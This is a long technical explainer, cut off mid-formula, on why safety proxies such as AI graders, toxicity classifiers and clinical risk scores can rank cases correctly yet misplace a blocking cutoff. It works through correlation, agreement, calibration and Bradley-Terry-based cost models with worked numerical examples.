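# Safety proxies that rank cases correctly but put the cutoff in the wrong place

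## How can a proxy be right about order and wrong about scale?

A safety proxy is a score that stands in for a harm too costly or too late to observe directly. Online platforms filter comments by a classifier's toxicity rating because no staff could read them all. Developers screen a chatbot's replies with an AI grader, a language model prompted to mark another system's output, because expert review is slow and expensive, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, point out. A cutoff turns the score into a decision: the system blocks every case that scores at or above some fixed value. (A higher score means more harmful throughout.)

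The intended boundary is the level of true harm at which the person picking the cutoff thinks blocking should start. The effective boundary is the level at which blocking actually starts. People usually support a proxy by citing its high correlation with the true outcome, but that correlation does not establish that the two boundaries coincide.

Suppose five chatbot replies have true harm of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a proxy scores them 1, 9, 25, 49 and 81. The proxy ranks the replies correctly, but its scores are too low. An operator who wants to block every reply with a harm of 50 or more sets the cutoff at a score of 50. The system should then block three replies, but it blocks only the most harmful one. The replies with harm of 50 and 70 get through because their scores are 25 and 49.

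These scores come from squaring the true harm and dividing by 100. An increasing but nonlinear function of this sort is a distortion. If the distortion is $f$ and the cutoff is $c$, the system blocks a reply of harm $h$ when $f(h) \ge c$, so the effective boundary is

$$h_{\text{eff}} = f^{-1}(c) = \sqrt{100 \times 50} \approx 70.7.$$

A cutoff of 25 would have blocked exactly the right three replies. In general, how far the boundary moves depends on the shape of the distortion and where the cutoff sits on the scale.

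### Measures of order

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely paired values follow a straight line. It divides the covariance of true harm $x$ and score $y$, which is the average product of their distances from their own means, by the product of their standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x \, \sigma_y}.$$

For the five replies, $r$ is about 0.97 because squaring curves the line only slightly. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of AI graders with human annotators, labels an $r$ of 0.80 or higher "Very Strong". It then applies a second test, Cohen's kappa, the rate at which two raters choose the same category, corrected for matches expected by chance.

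Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of values. Kendall's is the share of pairs of cases that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The five replies make ten pairs, all in the right order, so both coefficients equal 1. Neither coefficient changes when a strictly increasing function transforms the scores (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2026, *Assessing Monotone Dependence*), so both would equal 1 under any other strictly increasing distortion too, however large the sample.

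AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does the same job for a yes-or-no outcome. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{W + T/2}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs that match one harmful case with one harmless case, $W$ the number of those pairs in which the harmful case has the higher score, and $T$ the number in which the two scores are equal. If a harm of 50 or more makes a reply harmful, the example has three harmful replies and two harmless ones. All six pairs come out right and AUROC is 1.

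Spearman's coefficient, $\rho$, is closely related to AUROC. Walz and colleagues prove that, for continuous values, $(\rho+1)/2$ equals a weighted average of the AUROCs obtained by splitting the true outcome into harmful and harmless at every possible level, with most weight on the middle levels. A high Spearman correlation therefore gives some assurance that the proxy ranks cases correctly, wherever the intended boundary lies. It doesn't show whether the proxy's own cutoff is in the right place, because the formula doesn't include that cutoff.

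An error in scale does show up in the operating point, which is the share of harmless cases blocked and of harmful cases caught at a particular cutoff. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two shares against each other across all cutoffs, and a deployed system operates at one point on it. In the example, a cutoff of 50 catches one of the three harmful replies, while a cutoff of 25 catches all three, and neither blocks any harmless ones. Both points lie on the same curve, and the area under it (AUROC) is 1. Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, describe AUROC as a measure of potential predictive ability and say that judging a score's actual value in a given application requires different methods.

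The right way to check a proxy's scale depends on the true outcome. When harm comes in degrees, one can test agreement by comparing the score with the true value in each case. When harm either happens or does not, one tests calibration instead.

### Agreement, for graded outcomes

The distinction between correlation and agreement comes largely from medicine, where a clinic that wants to replace one measuring instrument with another must know whether their readings are interchangeable. Researchers used to check this with a correlation coefficient. In 1973 the chemists Westgard and Hunt objected that it was "of no practical use in the statistical analysis of comparison data". Altman and Bland quote this remark in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, where they look back on their own work, which became the standard statement of the point. They presented that work to statisticians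 in 1981, published it in a statistical journal in 1983 and then rewrote it for doctors.

That version comes from *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986). Two instruments correlate perfectly when their paired readings lie on any rising straight line, but they agree perfectly only when the readings lie on the line of equality, where both instruments give the same number. For example, if a skinfold caliper's readings are plotted against the same readings halved, the correlation is 1, but the two sets of numbers can't be used interchangeably. Similarly, if a proxy reports exactly half the true harm of each of the five replies, Pearson's $r$ rises to 1, but the top score is 45, so a cutoff of 50 blocks none of them.

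Bland and Altman also observed that correlation depends on how widely the sample ranges. In their data on two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out, $r$ was 0.94 overall but 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. They wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed worse in each part than in the whole. Similarly, a safety test set that runs from the plainly innocent to the atrocious will produce a high correlation almost regardless of how the proxy scores the middling cases, which are often the ones a cutoff has to sort.

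In place of correlation they proposed working with the differences. Take one instrument's reading minus the other's for each subject, and find the mean $\bar{d}$ and the standard deviation $s$ of these differences. The limits of agreement are

$$\bar{d} \pm 2s,$$

and about 95% of differences fall between them if the differences follow a normal distribution. For the 17 people in the breathing data, mostly colleagues and relatives, the mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute but $s$ was 38.8. The small meter could thus read about 80 below the large one or 76 above it, which Bland and Altman called unacceptable for clinical purposes. (They collected the data to illustrate the method, not to judge the meters.) This is a failure of agreement through scatter, with hardly any average error. The halved caliper is a failure through scale, with no scatter. A correlation near 1 is compatible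 with either.

For the five replies, score minus true harm gives −9, −21, −25, −21 and −9. The mean is −17 and the limits of agreement run from about −32 to −2, so the proxy understates harm in every case. Adding 17 to every score would not fix this, because the reply with a harm of 50 would rise only to 42 and still get through. Altman and Bland explain that the limits rest on the assumption that the differences do not vary with the size of the thing measured, but under a distortion they do. Here the gap is widest at a harm of 50, where the operator needed the score to be right. This is a reason to follow their advice to plot each difference against the average of the two readings, since the plot would show an arc that the limits hide.

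L. I. Lin condensed agreement into one number in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It measures how closely paired readings fall on the 45-degree line through the origin, which is Bland and Altman's line of equality. In the notation of Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement*, a page of course notes,

$$r_c = \frac{2S_{XY}}{S_{XX}+S_{YY}+(\bar{X}-\bar{Y})^2},$$

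where $S_{XY}$ is the covariance of the two sets of readings and $S_{XX}$ and $S_{YY}$ are their variances. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only under perfect agreement. The statistical software firm VSNi gives an equivalent form, $r_c = r \times C_b$, in which $C_b$ is a penalty for differences in mean and in spread:

$$C_b = \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad u = \frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1 s_2}},$$

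with $m_1, m_2$ the means and $s_1, s_2$ the standard deviations. Identical means and spreads make $C_b$ equal to 1.

The five replies have $r = 0.97$ and $C_b = 0.85$, which gives $r_c = 0.83$ (taking variances over all five cases). Nearly all of the penalty comes from the difference in means, which are 50 for true harm and 33 for the scores. Lin's coefficient therefore reflects the distortion, which no rank correlation can. But it averages over the whole range, so a reader who saw only the 0.83 would be unlikely to guess that two of the three harmful replies had passed.

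Researchers still often validate AI graders by correlation. In their review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues describe Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients as the common choice for continuous scores, though some studies also report the size of the errors. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both for two small open models compared with human ratings. Their Pearson correlations with the human ratings were similarly poor, at 0.28 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. But LLaMA scored 23.0 points above the humans on average and Qwen 9.5, a difference that would matter a good deal if both were given the same cutoff.

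### Calibration, for yes-or-no outcomes

A tumour is malignant or it is not. When the true outcome is an event, a score of 0.3 cannot be close to the truth in any single case, because the truth is always 0 or 1. What it can match is a frequency. A score is calibrated if, among cases given 0.3, about 30% turn out harmful, and likewise at every other value:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = p) = p.$$

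Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the parallel definition for a network's confidence in its own answers: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. (Bland and Altman use the word differently, for checking an instrument against known quantities.)

The calibration curve displays the property. One sorts cases into groups by score and plots the share of each group that proved harmful against the group's average score; a calibrated proxy gives a diagonal line. Expected calibration error is the average vertical gap between curve and diagonal, weighted by group size:

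$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share harmful}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\bigr|,$$

where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ cases.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, a classifier gives 700 a score of 0.1, and 10% of those are harmful. It gives 200 a score of 0.3, and 60% are harmful. It gives the last 100 a score of 0.6, and 90% are harmful. The expected calibration error is $0.7\times0 + 0.2\times0.3 + 0.1\times0.3 = 0.09$. A moderator who wants to block posts that are more likely harmful than not sets the cutoff at 0.5, which leaves up 120 harmful posts in the middle group. If the three groups had scored 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 instead, the calibration error would be zero and the same cutoff would catch those posts. AUROC is 0.83 in both cases because the ranking is the same. The calibration error of 0.09 looks small because 70% of the posts are in the group with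 no error.

When the outcome is yes-or-no, the intended boundary is a level of risk, and medicine has an explicit way of choosing one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The commonly recommended cutoff for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Among 894 women, the model's AUROC was 0.91, and at the 10% cutoff it flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours but also 164 of 460 benign ones. However, there were 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied, and the calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so a predicted 10% generally meant a somewhat higher real risk.

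Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme example. Dividing all of the model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged but puts even a woman at extremely high risk below the cutoff.

### Wrong scale, wrong order, lost resolution

A score can have three faults. It can be on the wrong scale, which misplaces the boundary, as in all the examples of distortion above. It can put cases in the wrong order. Or it can lose resolution, giving so many cases the same value that it barely separates them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found counterparts of all three when they compared AI graders with their successors. The table applies each fault to the five replies, which have true harm of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and an intended boundary of 50.

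| Fault | Scores | Pearson | Spearman | AUROC | Lin's coefficient | True harm of replies blocked at 50 | Cutoff that blocks exactly the harmful three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | 1, 9, 25, 49, 81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 90 | 25 |
| Wrong order | 10, 50, 30, 70, 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 30, 70, 90 | none |
| Lost resolution | 30, 30, 30, 30, 90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 90 | none |

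Wrong scale is the main subject here. It doesn't affect rank correlation or AUROC, so a proxy can pass the usual checks and still have it. It is also the only one of the three faults that a better cutoff can fix. If two replies have swapped places, any cutoff low enough to catch the one with a harm of 50 also blocks the one with a harm of 30. If four replies share a score, the system must block all four or none. Lin's coefficient is higher for the swapped scores (0.90) than for the distorted ones (0.83), even though a cutoff of 25 is enough to fix the distorted scores.

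## How wrong can a cutoff be when the correlation is nearly perfect?

Rank correlation and AUROC stayed at 1 for the five replies, and a short proof shows that no strictly increasing distortion can change them. Pearson's and Lin's coefficients do change, but sometimes so little that a coefficient can be 0.999 even when the cutoff blocks nothing.

### Why rank measures cannot detect a distortion

Let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be a proxy's scores for two cases and $f$ a strictly increasing function. If $s_i$ is larger than $s_j$, then $f(s_i)$ is larger than $f(s_j)$, and equal scores stay equal. Writing sgn for the sign of a number (+1, 0 or −1), we have for every pair

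$$\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(f(s_i)-f(s_j)\bigr)=\operatorname{sgn}(s_i-s_j).$$

AUROC and Kendall's coefficient depend on the scores only through these signs, since both just count pairs in the right order, pairs in the wrong order and ties. Spearman's coefficient uses ranks, but a case's rank is one plus the number of cases below it (with an adjustment for ties), which is again a count of signs. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) gives a population version that makes this explicit:

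$$\rho = 3\,E\bigl[\operatorname{sgn}(X-X')\,\operatorname{sgn}(S-S'')\bigr].$$

Here $X$ and $S$ are the true harm and score of one randomly drawn case, $X'$ is the true harm of a second, and $S''$ is the score of a third. Since $f$ doesn't change any of the signs, it doesn't change any of the three measures. *Statistical dependence* (2018) notes that applying $f$ can change Pearson's coefficient.

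The proof holds however well the proxy ranks cases. Suppose a mediocre classifier has an AUROC of 0.80 and gives scores between 0 and 1. Squaring the scores leaves the AUROC and every other rank statistic unchanged, but a cutoff of 0.5 then blocks fewer cases. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to vet its proxies, which checks ranking (with Kendall's coefficient and AUROC) separately from calibration, and it notes that the two are independent.

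### From a distortion to the cases it misjudges

For the five replies, the effective boundary was $h_{\text{eff}}=f^{-1}(c)$, the inverse of the distortion $f$ applied to the cutoff $c$. The same formula holds for any continuous, strictly increasing $f$, and the system blocks exactly the cases it would block if it measured true harm directly and used that boundary. No such boundary exists when $c$ is outside the range of scores the proxy can give. The system then blocks nothing if $c$ is above the range and everything if $c$ is below it.

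Call the intended boundary $b$, and let $G(h)$ be the share of all cases with true harm below $h$. The system misjudges the cases between the two boundaries, which make up a share $|G(h_{\text{eff}})-G(b)|$ of the total. At any one cutoff a pure distortion produces only one kind of error:

$$\text{harmful cases admitted}=\frac{G(h_{\text{eff}})-G(b)}{1-G(b)}\quad\text{if } h_{\text{eff}}>b,$$

$$\text{harmless cases blocked}=\frac{G(b)-G(h_{\text{eff}})}{G(b)}\quad\text{if } h_{\text{eff}}<b.$$

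How far the boundary moves depends on the slope of the distortion as well as on the error in the score. Suppose an operator sets the cutoff equal to the intended boundary, and the score there falls short by $b-f(b)$. To a first approximation,

$$h_{\text{eff}}-b\approx\frac{b-f(b)}{f'(b)}.$$

Where the score rises slowly, even a small shortfall moves the boundary a long way.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the effective boundary is the actual rate of harm among cases that score exactly $c$. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, use the same idea in reverse. For every order-preserving rescaling of a risk score, some cutpoint on the original score gives the same clinical benefit. Their main example is a calculator that American doctors use to decide who should take statins. Guidelines recommend the drugs for people whose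 ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 7.5%, but evidence suggests that the calculator substantially overestimates risk. If so, its effective boundary is below 7.5%, and doctors treat some people whose actual risk is below the guideline threshold.

### Errors in the middle of the range

In the examples below, true harm $U$ runs from 0 to 1 and every level is equally common, so $G(h)=h$. The intended boundary is 0.5 unless stated otherwise, so half of all cases count as harmful.

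Suppose true harm $U$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a case counts as harmful when $U$ exceeds 0.5. If the proxy equals $U^2$ and the cutoff stays at 0.5, only cases where $U$ exceeds $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.707$ are blocked. Cases between 0.5 and 0.707 get through, and they are 41% of the harmful ones. The Pearson correlation between the proxy and true harm is still 0.968, while Lin's concordance coefficient is 0.833.

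Pearson's coefficient is so high partly because it measures closeness to the best-fitting straight line, which here is $U-\tfrac16$. The curve's bend away from that line lowers the coefficient. The constant $\tfrac16$ doesn't affect the coefficient, but it shifts the effective boundary by the full $\tfrac16$. A proxy that followed the line exactly would have a correlation of 1 and an effective boundary of 0.667, so the constant alone accounts for most of the error.

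The same thing happens with real instruments. *Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003) discusses two ways of measuring bone density in the arm that correlated at 0.98. One tended to read 0.02 grams per square centimetre higher than the other, and nearly all the plotted points fell on the same side of the line where the two readings would be equal.

A proxy equal to $\sqrt U$ errs in the other direction, overstating harm everywhere except at the ends of the scale. With a cutoff of 0.5 on this proxy, the system blocks every case where $U$ is above 0.25. It catches every harmful case but also blocks half of the harmless ones. The proxy's Pearson correlation with $U$ is 0.980, higher than the squared proxy's, but the system misjudges 25% of all cases instead of 21%.

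Both are instances of a proxy $U^k$. The mean of $U^k$ is $1/(k+1)$, from which it follows that

$$\operatorname{cov}(U,U^k)=\frac{k}{2(k+1)(k+2)},\qquad \sigma_{U^k}=\frac{k}{(k+1)\sqrt{2k+1}}.$$

The standard deviation of $U$ itself is $1/\sqrt{12}$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{3(2k+1)}}{k+2}.$$

The table applies a cutoff of 0.5 to several such proxies. Rank correlation and AUROC equal 1 in every row.

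| Proxy | Pearson | Lin's coefficient | Effective boundary | Error at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U^{0.5}$ | 0.980 | 0.800 | 0.250 | blocks 50% of harmless cases |
| $U^{1.2}$ | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.561 | admits 12% of harmful cases |
| $U^{1.5}$ | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.630 | admits 26% of harmful cases |
| $U^{2}$ | 0.968 | 0.833 | 0.707 | admits 41% of harmful cases |
| $U^{3}$ | 0.917 | 0.663 | 0.794 | admits 59% of harmful cases |

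More extreme proxies still have high correlations. With $k=5$ the correlation is 0.82, above the 0.80 threshold for "Very Strong" in *Judge's Verdict*, but the system lets through 74% of harmful cases. With $k=0.1$ the correlation is 0.90, but the system blocks 99.8% of harmless cases.

In the table, a system with a correlation of 0.99 still misses a quarter of what it should catch. Bland and Altman made a similar point in 1986 about another team's comparison of the large and small breathing meters. That team found a correlation of 0.992. When it connected the meters in series, so that the same breath passed through both, the correlation rose to 0.996, which the team called a "material improvement". Bland and Altman commented that if 0.99 leaves room for material improvement, people need to rethink what counts as a high correlation in this kind of work.

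The damage also depends on how the cases are distributed, and the correlation is a poor guide to this too. Suppose the density of true harm falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at 1, so that mild cases are common and severe ones rare. A quarter of cases are then harmful, and most of those lie just above the boundary. The squared proxy with a cutoff of 0.5 now admits 66% of harmful cases instead of 41%, while Pearson's correlation falls only from 0.968 to 0.956.

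### A new version with the same ranking

With a cutoff of 0.25, the squared proxy's effective boundary is exactly 0.5, and the system makes no errors. The proxy's correlation with true harm is 0.968 whichever cutoff the operator chooses.

Suppose an operator has found this cutoff by careful testing, and the vendor then releases a new version that returns $U^3$. The new version puts every case in the same order as the old one. For two powers $j$ and $k$, the calculation above generalises to

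$$r(U^j,U^k)=\frac{\sqrt{(2j+1)(2k+1)}}{j+k+1},$$

so the two releases correlate at $\sqrt{35}/6\approx0.986$. If the operator leaves the cutoff at 0.25, the effective boundary rises to $0.25^{1/3}\approx0.630$ and 26% of harmful cases pass, where none did before.

When a new version replaces the distortion $f_1$ with $f_2$, the cutoff that keeps the old boundary is $f_2(f_1^{-1}(c))$. In this case it is $0.5^3=0.125$, half the old value. The operator could not work this out from a release note reporting a correlation of 0.986 with the previous version. With the cutoff left at 0.25, the share of cases blocked would fall from 50% to 37%, but an operator who saw only that drop could just as easily conclude that fewer harmful cases were coming in.

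### A distortion confined to the tail

In the examples so far, Lin's coefficient gave at least some warning. It gives almost none when the distortion affects only a small part of the range. Suppose the intended boundary is 0.95, so that only the worst 5% of cases are harmful, and the proxy is accurate up to 0.9 but rises at a fifth of the proper rate above that:

$$f(U)=\begin{cases}U & \text{if } U\le 0.9\\ 0.9+0.2\,(U-0.9) & \text{if } U>0.9.\end{cases}$$

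The operator sets the cutoff at 0.95, but the highest score the proxy can give is 0.92, so every harmful case gets through. Pearson's correlation is 0.999 and Lin's coefficient is 0.9987. The proxy ranks the cases perfectly, and a cutoff of 0.91 would have caught all the harmful cases and no others.

A case with a true harm of 0.95 scores 0.91, only 0.04 too low. But the slope there is 0.2, so the displacement is 0.04 divided by 0.2, or 0.20. That would put the effective boundary at 1.15, beyond the top of the scale.

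Lin's coefficient stays high because it is an average squared error in another form. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, reports the identity

$$r_c=\left(1+\frac{\text{MSE}}{2S_{XY}}\right)^{-1},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of readings and $S_{XY}$ their covariance. In the example, nine cases in ten contribute nothing to the MSE. The harmful cases contribute seven eighths of it, but they are few and their errors are small, so the total is only about 0.0002.

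Vallejos also gives a first-order approximation for the agreement between a quantity and a transformed version of it:

$$r_c \approx \frac{2g'(\mu)\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2\,[1+g'(\mu)^2]+(\mu-g(\mu))^2},$$

where $g$ is the transformation and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the original quantity. The approximation is rough: for the squared proxy it gives 0.73, against a true value of 0.83. But it contains only the value and the slope of the transformation at the mean. For the proxy with the flattened tail, where $g(0.5)=0.5$ and $g'(0.5)=1$, it gives exactly 1, whatever happens above 0.9.

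Other summaries of agreement do little better. The score minus true harm averages −0.004, and Bland and Altman's limits of agreement run from about −0.032 to 0.024. These limits contain 94% of cases, but every harmful case is among the 6% outside them. The probability of agreement is the share of cases in which two readings differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, and Vallejos cites a recommendation that it be at least 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.04, the proxy's probability of agreement is exactly 0.95, and the 5% of cases outside the tolerance are the harmful ones.

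High agreement does give some assurance about a cutoff in the middle of the range. Suppose the cutoff equals the intended boundary $b$ and the effective boundary lies a distance $\delta$ above it. Every case in between scores below $b$, so its score is wrong by more than its own distance from $b$. If harm is uniform, these cases alone contribute at least $\int_0^\delta t^2\,dt=\delta^3/3$ to the MSE, and therefore

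$$\delta\le(3\,\text{MSE})^{1/3}.$$

An MSE of 0.0002 limits $\delta$ to about 0.09. With a boundary of 0.5, a distortion with that error could admit at most about 17% of harmful cases. With a boundary of 0.95, the limit doesn't rule out admitting every harmful case, because they all lie within 0.05 of the boundary. Where cases are sparser than in the uniform example, errors add less to the MSE, so $\delta$ can be larger.

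No coefficient below 1 can rule out this failure. If the bend moves up to 0.98 and the boundary and cutoff both move to 0.99, Pearson's correlation rises to 0.99999, but the system still blocks none of the harmful 1%. A coefficient averaged over all cases, even one that measures agreement, is therefore weak evidence that a cutoff among a few extreme cases is in the right place.

Recomputing the coefficient for the tail alone is an obvious remedy, but the result needs careful interpretation. Among the top tenth of cases in the example, Pearson's correlation rises to 1 because the proxy follows a straight line there. Lin's coefficient falls to 0.14, which reveals the problem, but it can also fall when nothing is wrong. *Comprehensive Agreement Analysis of Colorimetric and Turbidimetric Total Protein Assays* compares two laboratory methods for measuring protein in spinal fluid. Lin's coefficient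 was 0.988 over all samples but 0.872 among the 97 samples in the normal range, which the study classes as poor agreement. Yet the limits of agreement were narrower in the normal range (−72 to 87 milligrams per litre) than over all samples (−136 to 145).

This is probably because the normal range is narrow, so even modest differences are large relative to the variation among samples. Pearson's coefficient fell within each part of Bland and Altman's breathing data for the same reason. The difference between score and true harm at the boundary, in the units of the score, does not depend on the range in this way. In the flattened-tail example it is 0.04, which one can compare directly with the slope.

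Spearman's coefficient is weak evidence even about order in the tail. It corresponds to a weighted average of AUROCs, and Gneiting and Walz give the weight as $6\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for a boundary with a share $\alpha$ of cases below it. Boundaries within the worst 5% of cases therefore receive about 0.7% of the total weight. A proxy that ranked all other cases perfectly but put the worst 5% in random order among themselves would still have a Spearman coefficient of 0.9999.

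Forecasters have run into the same difficulty with calibration. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, study forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, for example for the amount of rain. They show that a forecast that is calibrated in the usual sense is not necessarily calibrated for extreme outcomes. They also build on an earlier result that no proper scoring rule, the standard kind of measure of average forecast accuracy, can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. Training can add to the problem. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that a model trained to optimise a proper score may be miscalibrated, because the score also rewards sharpness and can favour it over calibration.

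When a decision uses a fixed cutoff, calibration at that cutoff matters much more than calibration elsewhere on the scale. Mishra and colleagues prove that, among all order-preserving rescalings of a risk score, one brings the greatest clinical benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the treatment threshold. A score can therefore be badly miscalibrated on average and still be ideal for that decision, which is the reverse of the example with the flattened tail.

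Scores that never reach a cutoff also occur in practice. In *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) fitted a simple model to data from GUSTO-I, a trial in heart attack patients, using only sex and one electrocardiogram measure. Above a threshold of roughly 0.23, the model flagged nobody. The cause may be that the model has too little information to identify anyone at high risk, rather than a distortion in its scores. In that case, lowering the cutoff to catch the missed patients would also flag many at lower risk, whereas in the constructed example a cutoff of 0.91 corrects every error.

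## When is correct order enough, and when does scale matter?

A distortion does harm only when someone's use of the score depends on its scale, and some common uses don't. Suppose a developer has a chatbot draft four replies and sends the user the one with the lowest harm score. Squaring the scores, or applying any other strictly increasing function, doesn't change which reply scores lowest. The function could even differ from prompt to prompt, because the developer never compares replies to different prompts.

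Blocking a fixed share of cases also needs only correct order. A platform with enough staff to review 1% of posts can send them the top-scoring 1%, so the cutoff moves with the scores. In the uniform example, an operator who blocks the top half of cases gets the right cutoff on both the squared and the cubed proxy without knowing the distortion. But the share stays fixed when the amount of harm changes. If 1% of posts are harmful one week and 2% the next, a platform that reviews only the top 1% misses half of the harmful posts in the second week, even with a perfect ranking.

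| Use | What the score must get right | Changes to the score that do no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several candidates | Order among those candidates | Any increasing function, even a different one for each set of candidates |
| Block a fixed share of cases | Order among all cases | Any increasing function, if it is the same for all cases |
| Block cases at a fixed cutoff | Which cases fall on each side of the cutoff | Any increasing function that leaves the intended boundary at the cutoff |
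| Compare systems by average score | Relative size of differences | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one |
| Rank cases by a sum of several scores | Size of differences, in a unit common to all the scores | Adding a constant to any score, or multiplying all of them by the same positive one |
| Keep average harm below a limit | The average itself | Only errors that cancel out |

Errors in scale can do more damage when scores for different harms are added together than when a single score is averaged. Suppose one reply has a toxicity harm of 0.2 and a privacy harm of 0.8, for a total of 1.0, and another has 0.7 and 0.2, for a total of 0.9. If the toxicity score is accurate but the privacy score is half the true harm, the totals become 0.6 and 0.8. The second reply now looks worse, even though each score still correlates perfectly with its own kind of harm.

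### Averages can put systems in the wrong order

A proxy can rank every case correctly and still rank whole systems wrongly. Suppose every reply from system A causes harm of 0.5, while half of system B's replies cause no harm and the other half cause harm of 0.9. B is safer on average, with a mean harm of 0.45. A proxy that squares the harm keeps all the replies in the correct order, but its average score is 0.25 for A and 0.405 for B (half of B's replies score 0 and half score 0.81), which makes B look much worse than A.

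No cutoff on the average score can fix this. A company that rejects systems with mean harm above 0.47 should reject A and accept B, but any cutoff low enough to reject A also rejects B. Taking the square root of each average doesn't help, because B still scores higher, at 0.64 to A's 0.50. The company would have to take the square root of each score before averaging.

A much milder distortion is enough to reverse the order of the two systems. Under a proxy $U^k$, A averages $0.5^k$ and B averages $0.9^k/2$, so B looks worse whenever $1.8^k>2$, that is, when $k$ is above about 1.18. The proxy $U^{1.2}$ therefore reverses the order, even though its Pearson correlation with harm is 0.998 when harm is uniformly distributed.

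Some pairs of systems are safe from reversal. For harm $X$ between 0 and 1 and a smooth increasing distortion $f$,

$$E[f(X)]=f(0)+\int_0^1 f'(t)\,P(X>t)\,dt.$$

If one system's share of replies above every level of harm is at least as large as the other's, its average score is at least as high under any increasing $f$. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If each system has the larger share at some levels, either can have the higher average score, depending on where $f$ rises most steeply. In the example, A has more replies above every level below 0.5, and B has more above every level from 0.5 to 0.9. Squaring gives more weight to the higher levels, where B has more replies.

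Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, warn that uncalibrated AI graders can reverse the ranking of real systems in this way. They tested five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts. None of the 95% confidence intervals they computed from raw grader scores contained the system's true average. Adding more prompts would have narrowed the intervals but left them centered on the wrong values.

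### Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero

Many harm scores come from comparisons. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and say which is more harmful, because people find this easier than giving each reply a number. Developers then train a network to produce scores that fit these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the scores of two replies, the model's probability that an annotator picks $i$ as the more harmful is

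$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\sigma(C_i-C_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Three replies with scores of −1, 1 and 3 therefore fit the annotators' choices exactly as well as they would with scores of −3, −1 and 1, but a cutoff of 0 blocks two replies in the first case and one in the second. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, describes the usual conventions for setting the zero point, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to give one chosen item a score of zero. Neither convention is based on where harm becomes unacceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score of this kind has no meaning as a probability, and that safety gating needs a further calibration step.

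Comparisons do fix a unit for the scores, so a gap of 2 means that annotators will pick the higher-scoring reply as more harmful 88% of the time. But the gap measures how reliably people agree on the order, not how much the harms differ. If everyone can see that one mild insult is slightly ruder than another, the gap between them may be larger than the gap between two dangerous replies that are hard to compare.

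More than one constant may also be missing. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a different way of learning from preferences, notes that scores are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare poems only with poems, the data don't determine how poems score relative to anything else. Since annotators of chatbots usually compare replies to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would fit their choices equally well. Only the network's tendency to score similar texts similarly keeps the prompts on a common scale.

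### How Safe RLHF anchors the zero

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to produce replies that score well on a model of human preferences. In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues, in *Safe RLHF*, split this model in two: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies for harmfulness, but they also labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and a reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model minimises

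$$\mathcal{L}=-E\bigl[\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)\bigr]-E\bigl[\log\sigma(s_wC_w)+\log\sigma(s_lC_l)\bigr],$$

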